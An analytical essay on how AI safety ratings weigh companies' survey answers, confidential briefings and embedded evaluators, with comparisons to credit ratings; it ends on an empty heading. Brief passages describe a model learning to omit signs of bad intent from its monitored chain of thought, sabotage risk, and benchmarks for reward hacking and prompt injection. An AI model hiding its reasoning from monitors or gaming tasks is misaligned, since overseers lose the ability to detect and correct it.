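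According to FLI, the G7 (a group of large industrial democracies) has used a voluntary questionnaire, the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, since February 2025. Companies answer questions in seven areas of safety and governance, including risk assessment, incident management and security. FLI's own survey largely leaves out security. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes all the submissions in full and released a report comparing them in September 2025.

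Of the nine companies in FLI's index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted reports to the G7 framework. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, and the three Chinese companies are not based in a G7 country. Of the six companies based in G7 countries, three answered the G7's questions and four answered FLI's. Government backing therefore does not seem to have made companies more willing to respond, although the sample is small and Meta alone accounts for the difference.

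FLI uses the G7 reports as one of its indicators, but it records only whether a company made a substantive submission. A company could therefore do well on this indicator even if its answers revealed poor safety practices. A reader who wants to compare the companies' answers would have to read the reports on the OECD's website.

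## How much a company's score rises when it cooperates

Companies that answer a rater's questions usually score higher than companies that don't. The answers may earn them points, but companies with good practices may also be more willing to answer, and they would have scored well anyway. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) is the best case for telling these explanations apart. Between 2023 and 2024, its team stopped searching for evidence and started asking the companies for it, but kept the same 100 indicators and standard for awarding a point.

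Whether a company deserves a higher score for cooperating depends on what the rating measures. The FMTI measures disclosure, so a company that reveals a new fact in its published report has become more transparent and deserves the point. Filling in a survey doesn't make a company safer, so its score in a safety rating should rise only if its answers are accurate and describe good practices that the rater would otherwise have missed.

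### From searching to asking

For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, researchers searched for public information on ten companies and let them contest the draft scores. The average score was 37 out of 100. For the second edition, about six months later, the researchers asked companies to report on the 100 indicators themselves and let them include previously unpublished information. Fourteen of the nineteen companies contacted agreed, and the average rose to 58 (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*).

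Changes in which companies were scored explain little of this rise. Cohere and Inflection dropped out after 2023 and six others joined, but the eight companies scored in both years gained 19 points on average. The six newcomers averaged 57.5, about one point less than the other eight, so earlier experience with the index doesn't seem to have mattered much either.

Bommasani and colleagues also recorded which information was new. On average, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which raised their scores by 14.2 points. Without it, the average score would have been about 44. The 14.2-point rise is probably the best estimate of what a company gains by answering, because it compares the same company's score with and without the new information. However, all fourteen companies had volunteered. A company that refuses to write a report probably has less it is willing to publish,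 so it would probably have gained less.

The difference between 44 and the 2023 average of 37 has several possible causes. Five of the eight returning companies were scored on a different model, and all eight had several months to publish more. Some may also have pointed the team to pages that its search had missed.

Three companies kept the same model in both editions, so their scores can be compared more directly. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, rose from 25 to 75 with Jurassic-2, Meta from 54 to 60 with Llama 2, and OpenAI from 48 to 49 with GPT-4. In its only new disclosure, OpenAI explained that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting text written by its models because the tool was inaccurate, and implied that it could not recognise GPT-4's output. The 2023 search had apparently missed almost no information that would have earned OpenAI a point.

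AI21 Labs had published much less but was willing to disclose more. New information accounted for roughly half of its points in 2024, and it released its first model card for Jurassic-2 while the team was preparing the index. The average gain of 14.2 points is therefore a poor guide to how much any particular company gained. A company's score rises most when it has published little and is willing to disclose more on request.

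Companies gained some of the new points by stating that they did not do something. For example, the index has indicators on data labour, the people companies pay to write or label training data. Microsoft, Mistral and the BigCode project, which Hugging Face and ServiceNow support, stated that they used no outside data labour. The average score on these indicators rose from 17% to 50%, but the new average among the other eleven developers was only 36%. Companies have little reason to publish such a statement unless someone asks, so a search of public documents will rarely find one.

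Companies that wrote a report also gained some control over the test, because each chose which of its models the team would score. Bommasani and colleagues advised them to choose by cost, capability and impact on society, but acknowledged that a company might have picked its most transparent model instead.

Answering can also lower a company's score. In 2023, the team sometimes found a passage that satisfied an indicator even though the company did not think it did. In 2024, if a company left such a passage out of its report, the team accepted that the company did not satisfy the indicator and scored that indicator 0.

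### Replying to the draft

In 2025, the FMTI team sent companies draft scores with its reasons for each score, so a company could see what was missing from an answer and supply it. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. Wan and colleagues attribute a small part of the change to their efforts to apply the same standard to every company.

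They do not say how many companies this average covers. Scores are whole numbers, so with thirteen companies or fewer, an average of 9.71 is only possible if seven companies gained a total of 68 points. These are probably the seven companies that had written their own reports. If so, their average rose from about 44 before they replied to 54 afterwards. These companies had already had four to six weeks to answer every question, but still gained an average of almost ten points by discussing the draft in emails and video meetings.

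AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points, and finished with 66. Its draft score of 47 would have put it only one point above Anthropic.

Wan and colleagues name two companies that replied but had not written a report: Anthropic, which scored 46, and DeepSeek, which scored 32. The other four companies without their own report averaged 18. Within this group too, companies that cooperated more scored higher, but six companies are too few to show that replying raised the scores.

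### Who wrote the report in 2025

The table shows all scores for the thirteen companies in the 2025 edition. A dash means the team didn't score the company that year.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | IBM |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Writer |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | AI21 Labs |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | FMTI team; Anthropic replied to the draft |
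| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Google |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Amazon |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | FMTI team; DeepSeek replied to the draft |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Meta |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | FMTI team |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | FMTI team |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | FMTI team |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | FMTI team |

In one passage, the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit the overall average of 40.69.

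Wan and colleagues write that the team's reports scored around half as high as the companies' reports. The scores in the table average 25 for the team's reports and 54 for the companies', a gap of 29 points. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to information in the companies' reports that the team could not have found, or could have found only with difficulty. One example is a chart of how the staff who build the model are organised, which companies seldom publish.

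The clearest evidence that cooperation raises scores comes from the 34 indicators on how a company builds its model, including the training data and computing power it uses. On 59% of them, only companies that had written their own reports scored a point. The same was true of 17% of the indicators on the model itself and 22% of those on its use after release. But IBM scored on all 34 indicators about building the model, so one unusually open company could account for much of the 59%.

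The paper also states that companies without their own reports scored on 25% of the indicators on building the model, 57% of those on the model itself and 51% of those on its use after release. But those percentages would give about 44 points in total, and these companies averaged only 25. The figures fit if they are shares of the points scored by companies that wrote reports. Those companies would then average about 14 points to the others' 3.5 on building the model, 17 to 10 on the model itself, and 23 to 12 on its use. The gap in points would be about as large on use as on building the model.

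Some of the scoring rules also favour a company that writes its own report. For example, a company that trains its model on rented computers may not know how much energy the training used. It still gets the point if it says so and names the supplier that has the figure. The FMTI team can't make that statement on a company's behalf. The 2025 template also included sample answers, and almost all of IBM's answers copied their format.

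Asking companies brings out some information that a search cannot find. Wang and colleagues had found no public information on how eleven of sixteen companies protected their model weights. In the 2025 FMTI, eight of thirteen companies disclosed enough to get the point for weight protection, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures. The two studies covered different companies and used different indicators, so the numbers don't measure the effect exactly.

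### Were the report writers more open anyway?

Wan and colleagues compared companies that wrote reports with those that didn't, using six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something to the public, such as its model weights, its terms of use or a log of changes to the model. The FMTI team could have found all of these without the company's help, so writing a report should have made no difference. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six and the others averaged 3.5, so the report writers were more open even on these indicators.

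This result allows a rough estimate of how much of the 29-point gap between the groups greater openness explains. If the companies without reports had trailed by the same proportion on all 100 indicators, they would have averaged about 41 instead of 25, so openness would explain about 13 points. But all thirteen companies got the points for terms of use and a change log, so those two indicators can't show a difference between the groups. On the other four, the averages were 2.6 and 1.5. The same calculation then gives an average of about 31, and openness would explain about 23 points. Four indicators are a very weak basis for an estimate, and these are hardly typical of the other 96. Still, the results suggest that a large part of the gap, and possibly most of it, would exist even if no company had written a report.

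Anthropic's score also shows that a company can do well without writing a report. Anthropic scored five points higher than Google, seven higher than Amazon, eleven higher than OpenAI and fifteen higher than Meta, all of which had written reports. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same score on 85 indicators. Anthropic scored on thirteen others that OpenAI missed, and missed two that OpenAI scored on, which covered OpenAI's bug bounty and how it deletes user data. Anthropic still cooperated in other ways. It had written a report in 2024, and the team described its engagement in 2025 as extensive.

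Companies can also write a report that leaves out much of the requested information. Amazon acknowledged in its report that it does not publicly disclose information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. Google argued, for instance, that figures on the computing power used in training could help competitors work out its methods.

The scorers knew which companies had cooperated and had spent months corresponding with some of them. This could have made them more generous. Wan and colleagues disclose that Stanford has partnerships with Google and IBM, and say these had no effect on the scoring. IBM came first, but Google scored lower than Anthropic, so the scores show no clear pattern of favouring partners. Readers can check the points against the published reports.

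### How much of the fall in 2025 comes from non-participants

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40, but cautioned that the criteria had changed. The companies scored and the sources of evidence had also changed. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, compared with 30% in 2025. Every company scored in 2024 had written a report, but almost half of those scored in 2025 had not.

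The fall is much smaller among companies that kept taking part.

| Companies | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote reports in both years | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

About half of the fall in the average score comes from adding Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which wrote no reports and averaged 21.5. Another 2.6 points come from losing five companies that averaged about 63 in 2024. The remaining six points come from the fall among the nine companies scored in both years, and Mistral accounts for four of those points.

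Nobody can tell what the four new companies would have scored if they had written reports. Leaving them out would have raised the average but hidden how little some important developers disclose. The headline figure fairly describes the thirteen companies in 2025, but it is a poor measure of how much the industry changed in a year.

The seven report writers' scores fell slightly as a group, but some individual scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other five lost between 2 and 29. Some of the losses reflect information that companies disclosed in 2024 but withheld in 2025. For example, OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it had used.

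Changes to the indicators make the comparison even harder. The team kept only 9 of the 100 the same, adapted 36 from older ones and wrote 55 new ones. It also made several stricter. In 2024, a company could get a point for describing its model's capabilities as generally as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. A company could therefore lose points without disclosing any less.

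Anthropic and Mistral wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so their change in score gives some indication of what a company loses by stopping. Anthropic lost 5 points and Mistral lost 37. The lack of a report can't be the only cause of Mistral's drop, because Mistral chose an open-weight model in 2024 and the team scored the company on a closed one in 2025. Meta lost 29 points even though it wrote a report.

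A 2026 edition could show whether the companies' scores recover, but Stanford does not seem to have published one yet. The 2026 journal paper by Wan and colleagues covers the 2025 edition.

### Survey respondents in FLI's index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) converts its letter grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. In the summer 2026 edition, the five companies that answered its survey averaged 1.83, close to a C-, and the four that did not averaged 0.58, slightly below a D-.

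| Company | Answered the survey | Score | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

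Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for most of this gap, and they also publish far more about their safety work than most of the other companies. FLI's reviewers would probably have ranked them at the top without the survey, so the gap doesn't measure the survey's effect.

A company can gain little by answering the survey. Z.ai answered it and scored only 0.01 more than Alibaba Cloud, which did not. Both got a D for sharing information. On governance, Z.ai got an F and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, although whistleblowing, a governance issue, is the largest topic in the survey. Z.ai may have gained so little because it gave few details and some of what it said was unflattering.

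xAI and Meta seem to provide better evidence, because each changed its behaviour. xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth place to seventh. Meta started answering and rose from sixth to fourth. If answering raises a company's grade, this is the pattern one would expect.

But one cannot attribute xAI's fall to its silence, since the companies had half a year to change their models and policies, and FLI had new evidence on all of them. DeepSeek, like xAI, fell from a D to an F, although it had answered neither survey. OpenAI and Z.ai answered both surveys and still got lower grades than in winter. xAI also got an F for current harms, a domain that the survey hardly touches.

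xAI's drop of three places also looks more dramatic than the scores behind it. The companies now ranked fifth to ninth are all within 0.55 points of one another, and xAI would have needed only 0.24 more to come fifth. A few changed grades from individual reviewers could have that effect.

FLI's grading sheets already highlight the evidence that comes from companies' survey answers, so FLI could ask some reviewers to grade the sheets with those passages removed. Comparing their grades with those of reviewers who saw everything would show how much the answers helped each company. With only a few reviewers in each group, however, a small effect would be hard to detect.

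### Credit ratings that nobody requested

Credit rating agencies face a similar problem. They usually rate borrowers who have asked for a rating and can show them internal figures, but they sometimes rate borrowers who have not asked, mostly from public information. These unsolicited ratings tend to be lower. Economists, including Bannier, Behr and Güttler (2010), have considered two main explanations.

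Two things could explain why borrowers who don't request a credit rating get lower grades. One is self-selection. Borrowers who know their finances are sound have more reason to request a rating, so those who don't are weaker on average and deserve their lower grades. The other is the agency's caution. If it knows less about a borrower, it may choose a lower grade to avoid the embarrassment of having praised a company that later defaults.

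Records of defaults can help separate these explanations. If agencies are too cautious about borrowers they know less about, borrowers with unsolicited ratings should default less often than borrowers who requested their ratings and got the same grade. If unsolicited ratings are low only because the borrowers are weak, the two groups should default about equally often.

Both explanations have counterparts in AI ratings. The six public indicators in the FMTI point to self-selection, since companies that wrote no report were also less open elsewhere. A rater makes caution a fixed rule when it gives 0 for missing information, as FLI does for whistleblowing policies. This rule suits a transparency index better than a safety rating, because a transparency index is meant to measure what information is missing.

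AI raters can't yet use a test like the one for credit ratings. Credit agencies have rated thousands of borrowers, and a default is fairly easy to recognise. FLI grades only nine companies, and there is no agreed outcome for checking whether those that stayed silent were less safe than those that answered.

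## Briefings and documents given in confidence

A company may have good reason not to publish some information but still be willing to show it to a rater who promises to keep it secret. For example, publishing a description of how it protects its model weights would help thieves. It may also have good reason to share only in confidence its test results for unreleased models, records of internal incidents, and the number of people working on safety.

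A rater with this kind of access can also ask follow-up questions, and the answers may correct the company's own account. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to review one of its risk reports. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Companies monitor this text for signs of bad intent, so a model that has learned to leave them out is harder to catch. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that this might be wrong, and revised parts of its report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the exchange.

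### Whether any scorecard uses confidential evidence

None of the four raters has a stated method for using confidential evidence, and no other public scorecard of AI developers is known to grade on it. A rating sold privately to investors or insurers might use such evidence without outsiders knowing.

Confidential evidence can still affect the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) ratings indirectly. One of FLI's indicators is whether outside experts have reviewed a company's safety evaluations, and a published review may rest on material that FLI never sees. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are examples, and METR lists five of them between October 2025 and November 2026.

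In these reviews, METR assesses one company's argument about one kind of risk and judges each claim separately. The reviews are not ratings, because METR doesn't rank companies. In the 2025 review, it marked the information and the reasoning behind each claim as sufficient, significantly flawed but not enough for METR to reject the report's conclusion, or flawed seriously enough for METR to reject it.

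### The terms of one review

The 2025 report was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic sent a draft to a small team at METR on 20 August, marking what it planned to remove from the public version. The two organisations had a mutual non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and the redactions without revealing anything confidential.

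Anthropic chose the first documents, which included the full report, a draft review by one of its own teams, and samples of data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour. METR then sent a checklist of ten assumptions its judgment would depend on, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. METR asked Anthropic to confirm or explain each one and to let employees read the answers.

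METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a weak check on ten answers. METR also states that it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown.

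Anthropic then read METR's review before publication. METR understood, informally, that Anthropic was checking for leaks and not approving conclusions, and Anthropic changed nothing. However, the review had already changed a lot over two months of discussion. An earlier draft listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version lists 3 and 9. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in its report, which is good for safety. But a rater who helped a company improve a document and then graded it would partly be grading its own advice.

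METR could publish its conclusions and disagreements but not Anthropic's answers to the checklist. It agreed that the risk of sabotage was low, though it thought some of Anthropic's reasoning might be overconfident. It also found the redactions justified. They covered information competitors could use, such as how Anthropic filters its training data and how its models differ between generations.

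The later reviews were similar. For METR's March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic shared five passages it had removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. An evaluator who can look through internal systems depends less on the documents the company chooses to share, but how much less depends on the terms, which the companies and the evaluators then had to negotiate. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared revealing trade secrets.

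Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October and is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly dispute. The top tier, which so far includes only METR, adds access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November, each on different terms.

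| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with office space, company hardware and about the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto on findings about risks, incidents and practices; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
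| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Models, documents and researchers approved by OpenAI, for six weeks | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo also agreed not to publish what employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing one employee's mistake as fact, but an employee's warning may also go unpublished if Apollo cannot see the only records that could support it.

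METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in a single training run, the company's largest of its kind so far. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader assessment. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. It will publish some of them, but the arrangement resembles contract work more than an outside assessment.

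Critics argue that OpenAI's terms fall short of its pledge. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but pointed out that the evaluators have no access to Slack and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A safety rater would want that check because it would show whether the company follows its published framework. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluating team. These are pilot projects, though, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow theirs in early 2027 with a longer one that has broader access.

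### What readers and rivals cannot check

Readers can look up the survey answers behind FLI's score for Google's whistleblowing policy and dispute the score. They can't do this with METR's 2025 review, because one of METR's significant disagreements with Anthropic rests partly on a confidential checklist answer about pressure on the model's reasoning. Anthropic had published some information on the subject in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so readers had part of the evidence, but they have to rely on METR's account of what the checklist answer added.

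Competitors also lose the chance to dispute claims made in confidence. If a company says in a private briefing that it does something no other company does, its competitors see only the higher grade. The rater could ask a competitor about the claim, but that might reveal who made it.

Companies can also influence a confidential review by choosing what to show. Even an honest selection may be one-sided, because staff pick documents that support their argument. According to Apollo's announcement, OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. The intellectual property exception is hard to apply narrowly, because the details of how a company trained a model are both a trade secret and evidence of how the model will behave.

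Extensive access to company documents is of limited use if raters don't have time to read them. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who examined one OpenAI incident in 2026 spent six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. A public scorecard would need many times that effort to examine nine companies in the same way.

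### Dependence on the companies

A rater who relies on private briefings risks losing them by giving a low grade. METR tries to limit this pressure by refusing money from AI companies and donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use the companies' models extensively without paying, which it discloses in the account of its funding on its website. A company that disliked METR's findings could stop providing this access, although that would look bad.

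Other evaluators have closer ties. Anthropic pays Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as an evaluator. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Under such a rule, Accenture would probably have to choose between evaluating Anthropic and being its business partner.

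Secrecy also restricts what an evaluator can say about a company elsewhere. METR (2026), in a post on its confidentiality rules, tells staff to use only public information when commenting on AI developers and, outside official communications, to avoid sweeping statements, such as saying that no company has a certain capability. METR also warns that even confirming that it doesn't have access to something can give information away. A grade could also give information away, because if a company's security score rose sharply with no public explanation, competitors would learn that it had shown the rater something impressive.

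A rater also has to protect what companies tell it in confidence. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by animal codenames such as "playful-panda", and rehearses awkward questions with new staff. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in May others probed its systems. METR (2026) then increased its spending on security, which it can afford because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch alone and without funding, could hardly have offered companies the same protection.

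### Ways to make a secret review more credible

An evaluator can publish the terms of its access so that readers know who chose the documents and who could change the text. METR does this in an appendix, which is how outsiders know that it interviewed only one employee in 2025. On 14 October 2026, METR proposed that companies allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that the public be told about access limits and redactions. Readers could compare results more fairly if every company in a scorecard accepted the same terms.

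Stating what is missing also helps, because readers then know what to ask about. Anthropic marked each redaction in its 2025 report where it occurred, and METR confirmed that the markings were accurate. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed what the public version left out: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of the redactions affected the conclusions, though readers have to take his word for this.

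METR (2026) published both the original and an updated version of its May 2026 review of another Anthropic report, with an appendix on the differences. This improves on the 2025 review, where readers learned how many issues had disappeared but not which ones. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also tries to indicate which of its conclusions rely on non-public evidence. A scorecard could similarly show each company's grade with and without the confidential evidence.

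Several reviewers are more reliable than one if they look at the same evidence. OpenAI's four evaluators mostly work on different questions, and Anthropic gave SecureBio one chapter of its August report while METR reviewed two other sections. Dividing the work this way covers more of it, but nobody checks whether a second evaluator would reach the same verdict. Checking would require a company to let two unconnected teams see the same files and publish separately, which increases the risk of leaks.

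Anthropic has also used its own model as a reviewer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Claude declared its conflict of interest and then assessed part of a risk report. Claude wrote that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had removed an entire incident, which Claude considered among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models are aligned. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. Readers therefore learn that something important is missing, but a model that Anthropic trains and controls can't replace an independent reviewer.

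Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its risk reports, and that governments and industry set standards for the evaluators. It would still matter who chooses the evaluator. A statutory auditor, by contrast, can have a legal right to see the records.

### Medicines and credit

The Access to Medicine Index shows that a public ranking can use confidential evidence. The Access to Medicine Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit, ranks 20 of the world's largest pharmaceutical companies on what they do to get medicines to people in poorer countries. It asks all of them for data and accepts some in confidence, such as information on research projects they have not announced. It can consider these projects in its analysis without naming them in the report.

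Secrets about drug research often expire. A successful drug goes through registered trials and an application for approval, so outsiders can later see whether a company's promising pipeline existed. Some secrets about AI also expire, for example when a company releases a model it had been testing. But a company may never release a model it uses internally, and its security measures can remain sensitive for years. An AI rater could therefore copy the medicine index's approach more safely for test results on upcoming models than for security measures.

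Credit ratings offer evidence of what private information can add to a rating. In 2000 the American securities regulator adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure, which stops listed companies from giving important news to selected investors or analysts before the public. The rule exempted agencies that published their ratings, so companies could keep briefing them privately. Jorion, Liu and Shi (2005), in *Informational Effects of Regulation FD*, found that share prices reacted more strongly to upgrades and downgrades after the rule took effect. A likely reason is that analysts had lost their private briefings while the agencies kept theirs, so investors learned more from a rating change.

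The regulator removed the exemption in October 2010 because the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of that year, required it. But the rule still lets a company share information with anyone who expressly agrees to keep it confidential. An agency could therefore sign such an agreement and continue to receive briefings, so the removal may have changed the paperwork more than the evidence agencies received.

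*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that rating agencies gave lower ratings after the Act and more often warned of defaults that did not happen. Investors also learned less from their downgrades. A loss of useful private information would explain these results, but the study examines the whole Act, which also increased the agencies' legal risk. The researchers think the agencies had become more protective of their reputations.

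## Checking what companies say about themselves

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it has to take companies' official reports as truthful. Its staff also prefer the companies' own documents to secondary reporting. This makes sense for finding out what a company has promised, but it means the company also wrote most of the evidence on whether it keeps its promises.

Raters can check a claim in several ways, from comparing it with the company's other answers to auditing its records. One such claim is Google DeepMind's answer that it has fully implemented its safety framework. FLI had no evidence that the answer was false, but it had no way to confirm it either.

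### From a bare answer to an audit

An answer with no supporting evidence is the weakest evidence. When Google DeepMind ticked "fully", it made a claim under its own name that its staff and competitors can read. A rater can compare such a claim with the company's other answers and comments. This comparison shows, for example, that OpenAI's testers have less freedom to publish than its ticked boxes suggest. But the rater won't notice a wrong answer if the company repeats it consistently.

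A linked document shows what a company's claim covers. According to FLI, it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement, and the company's framework doesn't provide for an internal or external audit. "Fully implemented" therefore doesn't mean that such a body exists or that anyone has checked. A document can also reveal a broken promise if the result should have been public, as with xAI's missing model card for Grok 4, but it can't show whether staff follow procedures that only they can see.

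Journalists and employees can report on those procedures. An employee might reveal that a team released a model before finishing a risk assessment that the framework requires. FLI credits investigative journalism with uncovering practices that companies had not disclosed. But such reports depend on somebody talking, and some companies attract far more reporters than others, so a lack of reports is weak evidence about a company that few journalists cover. FLI found no reports of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some of its reviewers thought this left little to evaluate, while others noted the clean record.

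A staff survey would be more systematic. FLI's description of best practice includes an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its grading sheets list no such survey for any of the nine companies.

An outside test measures the model directly, so the result doesn't depend on the company's own account. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a 17-benchmark tracker run by Gray Swan, an AI safety startup. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while the rate for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash was 62.8%. Another benchmark measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon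 did best on it, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts.

Tests like these can contradict a company's claims about its models, but they provide little evidence about its procedures. The high rate of reward hacking doesn't show whether Google DeepMind followed every step in its framework, and a low rate wouldn't either. Testers may also have ties to the companies they test. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls its findings, but it has developed 12 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's open models did very badly on both reward hacking and prompt injection, so these results show no sign of favouritism.

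An auditor with access to records could check most of Google DeepMind's answer. The auditor would list the steps the framework requires, ask for a dated record of each, and compare the dates with the model's release date. This could reveal a risk assessment written after the release or an approval that was never given. An auditor can still miss pressure that managers applied only in conversation.

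An audit is the strongest check on claims about what a company does internally. A direct test is usually better for claims about how a model behaves, because an auditor who reads the company's test records depends on the tests the company chose to run.

### How much a yes is worth

Suppose that 40 out of 100 companies have a certain practice, such as a yearly emergency drill. When a rater asks, 95% of the companies with the practice say yes, but so do 30% of those without it. A rater who doesn't check would credit 56 companies with the practice, 18 of them wrongly. Some of those 18 might be lying, while others might have misread the question or counted a plan as a practice.

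Now suppose the rater checks the answers and cuts the share of false yeses from 30% to 5%. Alternatively, suppose the rater searches public documents instead of sending a questionnaire. The rater then finds the practice at 70% of the companies that have it, and wrongly credits 2% of those that don't.

| What the rater learns | Companies with the practice | Companies without it | Chance that the practice exists |
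|---|---|---|---|
| The company says yes, and nobody checks | 38 | 18 | 68% |
| The company says yes, and the rater has checked | 38 | 3 | 93% |
| A public search finds the practice | 28 | 1.2 | 96% |
| A public search finds nothing | 12 | 58.8 | 17% |

All the inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often AI companies wrongly answer yes, and the rate surely varies from question to question.

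In this example, a rater who relies on unchecked questionnaire answers misses only 2 of the 40 companies with the practice but credits 18 that don't have it. A rater who searches only public information wrongly credits about one company but misses 12. Public information therefore leads to few mistakes when the rater gives credit and many when the rater withholds it, while unchecked answers have the opposite effect. Checking the answers removes most of the unearned credit, and a checked "yes" is then almost as reliable as public evidence.

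A company's "no" is also informative. Of the 44 companies that say they don't have the practice, only 2 (about 5%) do, compared with 17% of companies for which a search finds no evidence of it. This is one reason to value the unflattering answers in FLI's survey, such as Z.ai's statement that it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

Raters often need a questionnaire most when their search has found nothing. In the example, the search finds nothing for about 71 companies. If they answer like the others, about 29 of them will say yes, but only about 11 of those will have the practice. An unchecked yes after a failed search is therefore true only 39% of the time, compared with about 80% for a checked one. A rater who treats every yes as equally reliable will overrate companies when it has no other evidence about them.

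The result also depends on how common the practice is. If only 10 companies in 100 had it, the chance that a company really had it would be 26% after an unchecked yes and about 80% after a rater found public evidence of it. Some practices FLI asks about seem to be this rare. For example, all nine companies scored 0 for having an outside body certify their whistleblowing system. If one of them claimed to have this certification next year, FLI should ask to see the certificate.

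### Statements that did not match practice

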